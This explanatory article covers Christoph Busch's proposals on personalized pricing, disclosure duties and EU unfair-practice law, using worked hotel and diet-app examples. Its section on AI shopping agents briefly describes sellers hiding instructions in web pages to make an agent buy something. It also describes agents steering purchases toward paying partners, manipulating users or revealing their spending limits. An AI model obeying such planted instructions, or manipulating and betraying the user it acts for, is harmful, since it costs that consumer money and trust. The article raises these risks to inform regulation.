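# Christoph Busch on AI-driven personalization, personalized pricing and consumer protection

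## What is personalization in consumer markets, and why does Busch want it regulated?

Personalization in consumer markets means using data about a person to tailor the advertising, rankings, offers, prices or interface that person sees. Examples include a streaming service that suggests films based on a viewer's history and a shop that sends a discount code only to customers who look likely to leave. Charging different people different prices is much older than the internet. Esposito and Grochowski, in *Algorithmic Price Personalization*, the introduction to a Cambridge handbook, mention the possibility that individual prices were once more common than standard ones. But a modern online seller knows far more about a customer than a market trader could guess, and software makes it easy to act on that knowledge.

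Christoph Busch is a law professor at the University of Osnabrück in Germany. He has been a full professor since 2013 and has directed the university's European Legal Studies Institute since 2021, according to the European Law Institute's *Christoph Busch*. In 2017 he joined the council of the European Law Institute, an association of jurists that drafts model rules for European lawmakers. He has since left the council. He also co-chaired the group that wrote the institute's Model Rules on Online Platforms. He is a research fellow of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, according to CERRE's *Christoph Busch*. He chairs Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, which notes in *Prof. Dr. Christoph Busch* that he advises the European Commission on digital platforms. He has written on data and private law since at least 2018, when he and Alberto De Franceschi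 published an essay on "granular" legal norms, rules that lawmakers would use big data to fit to the individual.

Busch's main text on personalization is *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026), a February 2026 report advising the European Commission on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Amelia Fletcher is a professor of competition policy at the University of East Anglia, and Michèle Ledger researches platform and media regulation at the University of Namur. Six CERRE members gave the project support or input: Apple, CnaM, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok. Under the report's statement of academic independence, the views are the authors' alone and the members bear no responsibility for the content. The support is still relevant because several of these companies earn money from personalized advertising or recommendations and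 new rules would bind them.

### Personalized prices and dynamic prices

In personalized advertising, a trader uses data about someone to choose which advertisement they see. In personalized ranking, the trader uses such data to order search results or recommendations. A personalized offer varies the product, bundle or discount. A trader sets a personalized price for a particular consumer or group through automated processing of data about them. Much of this relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits or behavior.

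The data come from customer accounts and loyalty cards, from technical signals such as an internet address, and from advertising networks that follow people from site to site. Sellers can use even small signals. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Hepner (2026) gave the example of a seller that profiles a shopper as less sensitive to price after the shopper selects rushed delivery. For this example, Hepner cited a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition authority.

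A dynamic price, by contrast, changes with demand, supply or competitors' prices and is the same for everyone at a given moment. If a hotel raises a room from €90 to €120 for everyone when a nearby concert sells out, the price is dynamic. If it shows one person €90 and, at the same moment, shows another €120 because she has booked expensive rooms before, the price is personalized. Esposito and Grochowski point out that the two can converge in practice, since one customer's willingness to pay may rise along with the whole market. They also count a price as personalized when an algorithm gives selected customers discounts from a common list price. Dynamic pricing worries regulators less. The UK's competition authority, in its policy paper *dynamic pricing* (2025), found that the practice can be consistent with effective competition and good outcomes for consumers.

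### What a personalized price does to buyers and sellers

Suppose a hotel has three possible guests, who value a room at €60, €90 and €120. Each room costs the hotel €40 to supply. The hotel has no close rival, and guests cannot resell their bookings. A guest's surplus is what the room is worth to them minus what they pay.

| Pricing | Rooms sold | Hotel's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
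| €60 for everyone | 3 | €60 | €90 | €150 |
| €90 for everyone | 2 | €100 | €30 | €130 |
| €120 for everyone | 1 | €80 | €0 | €80 |
| Each guest pays their own maximum | 3 | €150 | €0 | €150 |
| €60 for the lowest-value guest, €90 for the others | 3 | €120 | €30 | €150 |
| €120 for the highest-value guest, €90 for the others | 2 | €130 | €0 | €130 |

Suppose a hotel room costs €40 to supply, and three guests would pay at most €120, €90 and €60. If the hotel must charge everyone the same price, it chooses €90 and earns €50 on each of two rooms. The guest who would pay €120 keeps a surplus of €30. The guest who would pay €60 stays at home, so the €20 gain from supplying a third room is lost. If the hotel knows each guest's maximum and charges it, it sells all three rooms, and the combined gain to the hotel and its guests rises from €130 to €150. The hotel receives all of it, including the €20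 lost under the single price and the €30 that the highest-value guest used to keep. Economists call this perfect, or first-degree, price discrimination.

Busch and colleagues hold that price discrimination is not harmful in itself and can open a market to people whom a uniform price shuts out. But they also warn that behavioral price personalization can let businesses extract the maximum surplus from consumers. A guest who pays €60 for a room worth €60 to them gets no surplus, so under perfect personalization the extra sale leaves consumers no better off.

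Cruder personalization can create value or only shift money from guests to the hotel, depending on which guests the hotel can recognize. If it can recognize only the thriftiest guest, it charges that guest €60 and the others €90. It earns €20 more than with a single price and makes no guest worse off; at €55, the thrifty guest would be €5 better off. If it can recognize only the biggest spender, it charges that guest €120, still asks the other two for €90, and sells the same two rooms as before. This shifts €30 from the biggest spender to the hotel and creates no value. Real sellers also personalize imperfectly. According to Esposito and Grochowski, all existing schemes sort consumers into clusters, and perfect personalization is not feasible at present, though they expect the clusters to get smaller.

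The outcome also depends on the hotel having no rivals. A second hotel with the same costs and data could win the biggest spender by quoting €119, the first could answer with €118, and so on down toward €40. Lombardelli and Patel (2026) argue more generally in *This time it's personal*, an article for the Bank of England, that better customer data could raise markups where competition is weak and can lead firms to undercut one another where it is fierce.

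### Harms beyond the price

Most of the personalization that people meet online is in advertising and recommendations, and it need not involve different prices. Busch and two co-authors see everyday benefits in this kind of personalization, because people get more relevant content and spend less effort searching. They therefore do not treat algorithmic personalization as a problem in itself.

They do object to personalization that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, such as age, mental infirmity, or emotional or financial distress. The hotel example doesn't capture this harm because it treats the value each guest places on a room as fixed. A lender who times an advertisement for the evening when someone is desperate is influencing how much that person values the loan, and the borrower may value it quite differently a week later. The authors consider personalized dark patterns, interface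 designs that adapt their manipulation to each user, particularly harmful.

Another objection is that personalization can use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or health. This objection applies even when no one pays more. A pharmacy that offers a discount based on an inferred illness saves the customer money, but it still uses information the customer may never have wanted it to have.

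Busch and colleagues also connect opacity with higher search costs. When a shop charges everyone the same price, a buyer can learn what she would pay there from a comparison site or a friend's receipt. When prices are personalized, she has to get a quote from each shop under her own identity. The same website can therefore help her find the right product while making it harder to tell whether the price is good.

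The total cost of personalization to consumers is unknown. In October 2024 the European Commission published a Fitness Check, an evaluation of three EU consumer directives, and estimated that the problems it had identified cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That sum also covers dark patterns, hard-to-manage digital contracts and other practices, so it is a poor measure of the cost of personalization alone.

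### How common are personalized prices?

Busch and colleagues describe personalized advertising, ranking and recommendations as widespread, but call the evidence on personalized pricing "still somewhat inconclusive". The law firm Freshfields reports in *Digital Fairness Fitness Check Part 3* (2024) that the Commission's 2018 and 2022 studies similarly found no consistent and systematic evidence of personalized pricing.

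One reason is that a price difference alone is weak evidence of personalization. Someone who deletes their cookies and sees an airfare drop may have seen a dynamic price change or a random test. In 2000 a regular Amazon customer deleted their cookies and saw the price of a DVD fall. Amazon replied that it had only been testing random discounts, and it refunded people who had paid more than the average. A convincing audit has to send shoppers who differ in a single trait to the same page at the same time, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance. Hannak and colleagues measured prices on shopping sites in 2014 and found that some sites gave discounts to mobile users or to people who had logged in.

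Over the three months to January 2026, the Bank of England surveyed more than 1,600 UK firms on how they set prices. Lombardelli and Patel report that personalized pricing is widespread in every consumer-facing sector and is the most common of three data-driven or rule-based methods in most of them. But the Bank defines it broadly, as any price that differs by customer characteristics or behavior, including loyalty schemes, and most of what firms do is that simple. In the same survey, 21% of firms used algorithms that respond to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and that share was expected to reach 31% within a year. Lombardelli and Patel suspect that fear for their reputation holds British firms back more than any technical obstacle. If they are right, present use understates what firms could do.

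The share of UK hotel rates that change at least monthly has risen from about 15% in 2005 to about 80%, yet hotel prices have gone up roughly in line with those of services with less dynamic pricing. This counts against the fear that dynamic pricing drives inflation, but average prices cannot show who gains from personalized pricing. In the hotel example, guests pay €90 on average under both the single price and perfect personalization, but personalization reduces their surplus from €30 to zero.

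In the United States, investigators have begun to examine individual companies. JD Supra's *Personalized Pricing* describes a reported FTC inquiry of December 2025 into the grocery platform Instacart, whose Eversight tool lets retailers test different prices. In January 2026, California's attorney general announced a sweep on the use of personal data to set individual prices. Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing* links the surge of attention to an investigation that Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports had published the month before. However, these inquiries may find price differences that are not personalized, since a retailer that assigns test prices at random can charge two shoppers different amounts without using data about either of them.

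Esposito and Grochowski are more confident than the Commission. They argue that empirical studies, press revelations and litigation leave no doubt that algorithmic pricing is commonplace in many sectors. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since Esposito and Grochowski include group prices and selective discounts, which are common. There is still little evidence that sellers often predict what an individual will pay and charge that price.

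### What consumers think of it

Busch and colleagues cite a 2023 consumer survey reported in the Fitness Check, in which 70% of respondents were concerned about how companies use and share their personal data, and 74% believed that companies misused their data or used it unfairly to personalize offers. The CERRE report doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. The figures reflect general distrust of data use. They don't measure how often misuse happens or address prices specifically. The Commission also ran its own survey for the Fitness Check. According to Freshfields, 41% of consumers found it difficult to understand how companies used their data, 37% had the impression that companies knew their vulnerabilities and used them commercially, and 34% said they had no way to opt out of personalization.

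Busch and colleagues cite Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius's finding, in *Does everyone have a price?* (2019), that many consumers consider it unfair when a seller exploits an individual's willingness to pay. More recent American figures are milder. The Manchester Times article *Is ‘surveillance pricing’ the next retail nightmare?* reports a Talker Research online poll of 2,000 Americans from December 2025, in which 29% were very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned about retailers using personal data to set different prices, while 28% had no view either way.

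Industry surveys have produced different results. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry policy blog, reported from a survey of 10,500 consumers in 12 European countries that Europeans overwhelmingly value the benefits of personalization. Both results can be true, because a person may like good recommendations and resent paying more than a neighbor, and people asked about "personalization" are likely to think of the recommendations. People also tend to expect to lose out when software sets prices. In a Bank of England survey on dynamic pricing, 44% of households expected to pay more because of it and only 8% expected to pay less.

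### The EU rules in brief

Several EU acts already apply to personalization. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, including profiling. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices. The usual test is how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The directive gives extra protection to vulnerable consumers, meaning members of an identifiable group who are especially susceptible to a practice because of infirmity, age or credulity. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lists what traders must tell consumers before they enter a contract, and the Omnibus Directive of 2019 added a duty to disclose when a price is personalized. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 similarly requires lenders to disclose when they personalize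 offers.

Other acts deal with particular services or technologies. The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries and has special rules for advertising and recommendations on platforms. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, may combine personal data for advertising. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers television, streaming and video-sharing services, including advertising that targets children. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

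On 11 November 2026 the European Commission added a proposal to this list, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Parliament and Council still have to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Nine months earlier, Busch and colleagues had argued that none of the existing acts offers a complete framework for harmful personalization across all traders. They think the misuse of personal data justifies intervention, provided that lawmakers target identified harms and preserve the benefits for consumers.

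## Does it help consumers to be told that a price is personalized?

Since 28 May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive has required traders who sell to EU consumers at a distance, for example through a website, to tell them before the contract, where applicable, "that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Lawmakers added this duty through the Omnibus Directive, in what Esposito (2020), in *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers*, calls a last-minute amendment. The article does not define a personalized price or specify what the notice should contain. Esposito thinks that, on the plain wording, one sentence saying that the price is personalized is enough.

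### What traders must disclose

Recital 45 of the Omnibus Directive, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the text, partly defines personalized pricing. It refers to prices that traders set for specific consumers or categories of consumers, using automated decisions and profiling of behavior to assess their purchasing power. Disclosure is meant to let people take "the potential risks" into account when they buy. But lawmakers did not explain how consumers should assess those risks, as Tjon Akon (2021) points out in *The Calculus of Data Disclosure and Price Acceptance*. Esposito thinks the article could require the trader either to make clear that it personalized the price or to give the buyer enough information to make an informed decision about that price. Esposito defends the second reading but concedes that the first fits the article's wording better.

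Under the first reading, as Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination and Consumer Protection* (2022), traders need not disclose the parameters behind the price or any benchmark to compare it with. The European Parliament had wanted them to disclose the main parameters, but the final text left this out. The same reform did introduce such a duty for rankings. A booking site therefore has to explain why one hotel appears above another in its search results, but the hotel need not explain why its room costs a particular guest €120.

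The GDPR may fill part of the gap. A trader that processes personal data to set prices must disclose that purpose. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the trader must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers disagree about when a price has such effects. Belgium's data protection authority has suggested that even an advertisement with a price reduction has a legal effect, whereas the European authorities' joint guidelines use the example of "prohibitively high prices". A €30 surcharge on a hotel room falls between the two. Grochowski and colleagues also observe that buyers may get this information in a different place from the price.

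It is also uncertain whether the duty covers personalized discounts. Tjon Akon infers that it covers a posted price personalized from the start, but doubts whether it extends to a common price that the trader then lowers with a personal promo code. If it does not, one of the more common forms of personalization falls outside the duty. A seller could raise its list price and send codes to everyone except the customers it expects to pay full price.

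The Consumer Rights Directive does not cover credit, which has its own rule. According to Tjon Akon, Article 13 of the Commission's 2021 proposal for a new Consumer Credit Directive contained a similar duty, and the directive adopted in 2023 requires lenders to tell borrowers when an offer is personalized. An offer includes more than a price, since a lender can also vary the size or length of a loan. Lenders also have a reason to treat customers differently that hotels lack, because borrowers who are more likely to default cost more to serve. A borrower who learns only that an offer is personalized cannot tell whether the lender based it on the risk of default or on how much interest the borrower would accept.

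Traders that omit the price notice may also face consequences under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. But to prove a breach, an authority first has to show that the seller personalized the price. This is difficult, and dynamic pricing makes it harder. Grochowski and colleagues suspect that this difficulty partly explains why Europe has so little evidence of personalized pricing.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission proposed a directive alongside the Digital Fairness Act to simplify consumer protection rules, COM(2026) 1110, which would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. The existing duty to disclose personalized pricing still applies. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open on the day of publication whether the Digital Fairness Act proposal would protect consumers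 well against price personalization.

### Can buyers use the notice?

In the hotel example, the guest who pays €120 and the guest who pays €60 would receive the same notice. Neither could tell whether they were paying more or less than the hotel's single price of €90.

The Commission's 2018 study of personalized pricing included an experiment with notices that would satisfy the plain wording of the duty. Esposito reports that the notices had little effect on awareness. Across all versions, only 35.9% of participants correctly understood whether they had received a personalized price. In the study's survey, 44% of consumers claimed at least some understanding of how price personalization works.

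Those results come from study participants, who probably pay more attention than ordinary shoppers. Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen, in *Personalized Information Duties* (2022), put the time needed to read the privacy policy of every website a person visits in a year at about 76 eight-hour working days. A price notice is far shorter, but it competes for attention with everything else on the page. The legal scholar Klaus Wiedemann similarly concludes that today's rules mainly protect people who actively look for information, in an article summarized in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Does It Really Cost* (2026).

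A notice that buyers barely understand could still influence sellers. Grochowski and colleagues cite experimental findings that merchants may avoid price discrimination when they know customers could find out about it. They also point to the criticism of Disneyland Paris in 2015 for charging visitors from different countries different prices. Lombardelli and Patel suspect that fear for their reputation restrains British firms. If so, a compulsory notice could add to that fear. But it would discourage the lower €60 offer as well as the €120 one, because both would carry the same notice.

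Esposito proposes that traders also disclose the impersonal price, meaning the price they would charge without using data about the buyer. Esposito argues that consent is the only valid basis under the GDPR for personalizing a price, and that consent is free only if the buyer can refuse and still get an impersonal offer. To use that right, the buyer has to know the impersonal price. A hotel could not avoid disclosure by saying that it never calculates an impersonal price, because on this view it has to offer one. Wiedemann agrees that traders need active consent. Grochowski and colleagues more cautiously call consent the least contentious basis.

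The hotel example also shows a weakness in this remedy, because the hotel sets the impersonal price itself. If it keeps that price at €90, the biggest spender refuses the surcharge, the thriftiest guest accepts €60, and all three rooms sell without anyone paying more than before. But it can instead post €120 and offer personal discounts, to €90 and €60, to the two guests who would not pay that much. Each guest then pays their maximum, and the disclosure shows two discounts and no surcharge. Rivals would limit this tactic, and so would guests the hotel cannot recognize, because they would see €120 and leave. These limits would be weak for a hotel with few rivals and good data.

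To prevent inflated reference prices, EU law requires a trader that announces a price reduction to indicate its lowest price over a preceding period, in principle at least 30 days. Grochowski and colleagues left open how this rule would affect personalized discounts. Even if it applies, it would offer little help once the hotel had posted €120 for a month.

Esposito also warns that a bare notice could leave buyers worse off. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, courts can review whether a price is fair only if the trader has not stated it transparently. If one sentence about personalization is enough to make the price transparent, courts cannot review a surcharge for fairness. To avoid this result, Esposito urged member states to require disclosure of "how much" the trader had personalized the price. They probably cannot do so because, as Grochowski and colleagues point out, the Consumer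 Rights Directive fully harmonizes the field, which prevents national lawmakers from adding their own disclosure duties. Esposito's proposal avoids this objection only if EU law already gives buyers the right to know the impersonal price.

Grochowski and colleagues would accept disclosure of either the main parameters or an impersonal price. Disclosing an impersonal price seems more practical when AI sets prices. Wiedemann notes that some of these systems receive only a goal, such as maximizing profit, and become so complex that the companies using them cannot explain a particular price. Those companies can still quote an impersonal price. Grochowski and colleagues would also give buyers more than the usual 14 days to withdraw from a distance contract if the trader breaches the disclosure duty. This would help buyers who later find a lower price, but many will never find one because they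 see only the prices meant for their own profile.

### Busch's first answer: fit the information to the person

In his 2019 essay *Implementing Personalized Law*, Busch accepts that most consumers neither read nor understand long standard notices, but he does not want to abandon disclosure. He thinks people receive too much information, much of it irrelevant to them. Lawmakers write for an average consumer partly because people can administer only fairly simple rules. Computers could handle more complicated ones, so the law could require personalized disclosures based on what each consumer needs to know.

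The trader would use data it already holds to select and order the information it gives each customer. An online shop can detect which computer a customer is using, so it would confirm that a program works on that computer and put the remaining details, such as the other operating systems it runs on, behind a link. A credit card company can see where a cardholder travels, so if it offers travel insurance to someone who regularly visits Iraq or Libya, it would have to display prominently that the policy excludes those countries.

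German law already has a crude form of personalized consumer protection. Since 2016, banks have had to offer advice to customers who use more than 75% of their agreed overdraft for at least six months. Busch suggests that lawmakers could use psychological data to adjust this threshold. He cites research that extraverted people on low incomes spend more on status goods than introverted ones, and imagines a threshold of 60%, or three months, for extraverts. Banks could infer personality from account data or social media, though Busch acknowledges that this would raise privacy problems. He gives no figures on whether the existing German duty has improved anyone's borrowing.

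Busch expects a disclosure system to make mistakes like Amazon's, which in his example keeps recommending erotic literature to a reader who bought *Love as Passion*, a work of social theory by Niklas Luhmann. He therefore wants traders to ask some users whether the information helped, run randomized trials of different versions, and update the content as people's lives change. This is also his reply to critics who doubt that lawmakers know what a stranger needs to hear. However, traders already use such trials to improve their own products. A hotel that tests price notices has reason to prefer the version that loses the fewest bookings, unless the law sets a different measure of success, such as how many guests understood the notice.

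An authority can check a standard notice by comparing the trader's text with the list in the law. To check a personalized one, it has to find out what data the trader had and whether the trader drew the right conclusions from them. Busch thinks that consumer associations and competitors, which do much of the enforcement in Germany, may be unable to do this. He calls for public authorities to audit the algorithms regularly and check the underlying data for errors and bias. In the abstract of a 2020 chapter, which The Living Library reproduces, he rejects the "false promise" that personalized law would bring perfect enforcement and argues that it may be harder to enforce than uniform rules.

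The proposal also relies on the practice that causes the concern, because a trader has to profile people to spare them irrelevant information. Busch's answer is a double opt-in. Consumers could choose between standard and personalized information, and a trader would have to personalize only if it already collected the relevant data for other purposes, such as advertising. A trader that knew more about a customer would have to make its disclosures more helpful.

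Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen accept that such a system can be lawful with informed consent, but they consider it politically dangerous. They cite research from 2012 in which an average of 68 Facebook "likes" could predict with 85% accuracy whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican. A legal use for such profiles would encourage businesses to build more of them. The double opt-in answers this objection only partly. No trader has to start profiling, but consumers have a new reason to agree to it, since those who refuse get less useful information. Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen would prohibit traders from reusing the profiles for other purposes, even with the user's consent. They also recommend personal information management systems, which store a user's preferences and filter information for the user, so that traders never need to see the preferences.

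### Busch's second answer: let the consumer's agent do the selecting

In 2019, Busch had considered a similar idea for privacy, in which assistants would compare a user's preferences with each website's data policy. An early web standard for this purpose, the Platform for Privacy Preferences of 2002, largely failed because too few companies took part.

By March 2026, Busch had extended the idea to consumer information in general in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*. An AI agent is software that can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a hotel and booking a room. It can read far more than a person can and pick out what matters to its user. The trader would supply the same full set of information to every agent, and each agent, rather than the trader, would tailor it. Busch calls this agentic disclosure. Unlike the 2019 scheme, it does not require the trader to profile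 customers in order to inform them.

Busch prefers that lawmakers respond to such agents by requiring more disclosure, in a structured form that software can process. They could instead require less, on the theory that an agent can find reviews and test reports by itself, but consumers would then depend heavily on the quality of their agents. He fears inequality between people with good and bad agents, opacity about how the agents work, and a lack of accountability when they fail. His model for richer disclosure is the EU's digital product passport, a file on a product's materials, manufacture and repair that will become mandatory for various product groups between 2026 and 2030. Few shoppers would read it, but an agent could use it to find, for example, the most repairable washing machine. More disclosure reduces the three risks but doesn't remove them, because a poor agent can still misread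 the file.

Busch (2026) proposes "compliance by protocol" in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a CERRE paper from July. The technical standards that agents and shops use to communicate would include the legally required information as mandatory fields, and a shop could not complete a sale through the protocol without filling them in. This could succeed where the 2002 privacy standard failed, provided that the law requires traders to take part. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the paper's series support or input, again under a statement of academic independence. These companies sell travel or build AI assistants, so they have a clear interest in how the law treats agents.

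Busch warns that an agent's provider might also steer purchases toward its own products or those of paying partners, and that consumers would find this hard to detect. An agent with access to a person's calendar, email and purchases could manipulate that person more effectively than any shop can today. Agentic disclosure therefore moves some of the profiling from the trader to the agent's provider. Dishonest sellers might also attack the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that make it buy something. Busch calls protection from the usual dark patterns a "plausible but unproven" benefit of agents. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) similarly says that agents can track price histories and read terms of service, but cautions against assuming that they are harmless because they are convenient.

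### What an agent would need to know about a price

Suppose the guest who would pay up to €120 sends an agent to book the hotel room, and the hotel quotes €120. The agent's options depend on what else the hotel discloses.

| The hotel discloses | The agent can infer | The agent can respond by |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | Nothing about personalization | Comparing other hotels |
| €120, personalized | Other guests may pay more or less | Requesting a second quote without the guest's data |
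| €120, personalized; impersonal price €90 | The guest faces a €30 surcharge | Claiming the €90 price, if the guest has a right to it |
| The same, plus the data used | Which facts raised the price | Correcting errors or withholding those data next time |

The current duty gets the agent to the second row at best. Even that is more useful to software than to a person, because an agent can respond to every notice without tiring. It could request the price again with no account or browsing history and compare the two quotes. Like any auditor of personalized prices, the agent needs simultaneous quotes and repeated comparisons, so a price history would not be enough.

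Sellers can obstruct such checks. Grochowski and colleagues discuss bots that would query shops while hiding the user's data or using invented identities, and they suggest legal immunity for researchers, authorities and perhaps members of the public who use them. They expect sellers to respond by refusing access to visitors who block tracking and by shielding their systems from inspection. They expect consumers to lose this "digital arms race" because sellers have more money and better technology. This is a good reason to make the hotel disclose the €90 price rather than leave the agent to discover it.

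The agent can itself reveal what the guest will pay, by logging in to a loyalty account or passing on a spending limit of €120. Its provider may have little reason to prevent this, because a provider that earns a percentage commission makes more on a €120 booking than on a €90 one. To be useful, the agent has to keep the limit private and act only for the guest.

Price histories become useful once the hotel discloses an impersonal price. If the hotel raises its list price to €120 and gives most guests personal discounts, an agent that has recorded earlier list prices can detect the change, but it cannot make the hotel sell at €90. If every comparable hotel nearby does the same, the guest can pay €120 or stay at home, unless the law gives the guest a right to refuse personalization and limits how the hotel sets the impersonal price. The agent also cannot verify that the hotel calculated the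 impersonal price without personal data. Verifying this requires an authority with access to the pricing system, as in the audits Busch proposed in 2019.

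## Does existing EU law on unfair commercial practices cover AI-driven targeting?

Suppose a diet app sells an annual plan for €80. One user opens it after midnight for the third night running, enters her weight four times and reads articles about weight gain. The app's software infers that she is distressed. It offers her the plan for €40 if she subscribes within 15 minutes, and shows a countdown. She subscribes. Because she paid half the usual price, a notice that the price was personalized would do little for her. Her complaint would be that the app targeted her when she was in no state to decide and then hurried her.

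The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law in this area, applies to all traders who deal with consumers. It does not mention AI or dark patterns. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), the directive bans some practices outright. Any other practice is unfair if it misleads, is aggressive or breaches professional diligence, and if it causes the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

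### How the directive's tests apply to the diet app

Professional diligence is the skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to show consumers, in line with honest market practice or good faith. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, traders should take appropriate measures to keep their interfaces from distorting consumers' decisions. An authority does not have to prove intent. In *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, Busch and Fletcher (2024) infer that a trader must avoid designs whose harmful effects it could reasonably foresee. A company that builds a distress detector and connects it to a sales prompt can foresee that some buyers will be in a poor state to make decisions. A breach is harder to establish if the company only set its software to maximize subscriptions and the software found the late-night pattern by itself. The authority would then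 have to argue that a careful company would have checked whom the offer was reaching.

A practice that breaches professional diligence is unfair only if it also materially distorts consumers' behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause, or be likely to cause, them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Because likely distortion is enough, an authority need not prove what this particular user would have done. But it must separate the clock's effect from the discount's, since many people would buy at €40 without any pressure. The guidance counts decisions to "pay" with attention or data as transactional. Busch and Fletcher find it less obvious that the directive covers lost time or emotional harm. If the offer only makes the user more anxious and she closes the app, she may have no claim under the directive.

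The ban on misleading practices works best if the clock is false. The directive's blacklist, Annex I, prohibits false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time, and an authority does not have to show that the claim deceived anyone. If the €40 offer is still there after 15 minutes, the company has almost certainly broken the law. The directive also lets authorities require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims. Busch and Fletcher cite research that found similar false pressure on shopping sites whose displayed stock fell on a fixed, recurring schedule.

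If the offer really expires, the app's message is not false. Busch and Fletcher think that even a true statement about stock can mislead if the trader frames it in an alarmist way, and the same argument could apply to a true deadline. But the ban on aggressive practices, which covers harassment, coercion and undue influence, fits this case better. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The company could reply that a bad night is not grave enough, or that it knew only that its software had given the user a high score. The second reply is weaker if the software labels users as distressed than if it only predicts who will subscribe.

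An authority usually judges a practice by how the average consumer would likely react. A stricter standard for vulnerable consumers applies when the practice affects a clearly identifiable group and the trader could foresee this. People with eating disorders might be such a group, but people who are upset late at night are harder to define as one. Busch and Fletcher say it is unclear how far the directive covers vulnerability that depends on the situation. Under the Commission's guidance, which does not bind courts, an authority can even judge a highly personalized practice by the likely reaction of the single person the trader targeted.

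### Why personalized pressure is hard to prove

An inspector who downloads the app and behaves like a satisfied customer will never see the clock. The user who saw it probably took no screenshot and may not suspect that the app chose when to show it. Busch and Fletcher add that even the supplier may not know how its software presented a choice on a specific occasion.

The best evidence is often in a company's own trials. For example, a company might test three offers, each on 500 users whom its software has flagged as distressed.

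| Offer | Subscribers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| €80, no clock | 10 |
| €40, no clock | 40 |
| €40, with clock | 60 |

The discount adds 30 subscribers and the clock adds another 20. About a third of the people who subscribed with the clock running would therefore not have subscribed at the same price without it. To find out whether distress makes people more susceptible, the company would have to repeat the trial with users it had not flagged.

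Such figures would help an authority but would not be enough to decide the case. Busch and Fletcher point out that these trials show how a design changes choices but not whether those choices are good, so the two suggest adding a short survey right after the choice. The company could also stress that 440 of the 500 users who saw the clock did not subscribe. It would argue that the clock influenced only people less careful than average, whom the general test does not protect.

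### Busch's answer in 2018 and 2024

Busch's early work on algorithms dealt with a different kind of manipulation, in which someone distorts what a system shows. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a study for the publicly funded German big-data project ABIDA, Busch (2018) distinguished between manipulation by a system's operator and manipulation by outsiders. His example of the first was the Commission's accusation that Google had placed its own price-comparison service above its rivals' in search results. His examples of the second included fake reviews and automated accounts that try to sway opinion on social media. He argued that people expect such systems to be objective, and that the systems' opacity makes the distortion much harder to detect. The diet app manipulates by choosing when to show something, even though everything it shows may be true.

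Busch found that neither German nor EU unfair-competition law had explicit rules on algorithmic decisions. But both were technology-neutral, and he derived some requirements from them, chiefly on transparency and misleading practices. For example, a search engine could include paid results but had to disclose that they were paid, because users assume that results are based on neutral criteria. The same reasoning would apply to the false clock. His short discussion of unfair-competition law did not cover aggressive practices, which matter most if the clock is genuine.

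By May 2024 the manipulation of individual users had become the main subject. Amazon, TikTok and other companies supported or gave input to Busch's report with Fletcher, as did the French and British media regulators, Arcom and Ofcom. The authors prefer the term "harmful online choice architecture" to "dark patterns" or "deceptive patterns", because a design, such as one that nags users, can harm people without deceiving them and without anyone intending harm. They conclude that the directive "appears flexible enough to cover and sanction most categories" of such designs.

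Busch and Fletcher made an exception for personalization. With enough data and testing, a company can build a "persuasion profile", a record of which kinds of pressure work on a particular person. One user might respond to a countdown, another to a message that friends have already joined, and a third to a default setting. Busch and Fletcher saw merit in relatively strong rules for personalized dark patterns built on such profiles, mainly because these are hard to detect and prove. They suggested that lawmakers could ban personalization based on a person's emotional state. Such a ban would cover the diet app even if the clock were genuine. An authority would still have to prove that the software had used the user's emotional state, but no longer how the offer had affected anyone's decision.

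### The average consumer after *Compass Banca*

When Busch and Fletcher wrote, it was uncertain whether the "average consumer" in EU law could have ordinary human biases. They thought so, and a case on the question was pending before the EU Court of Justice.

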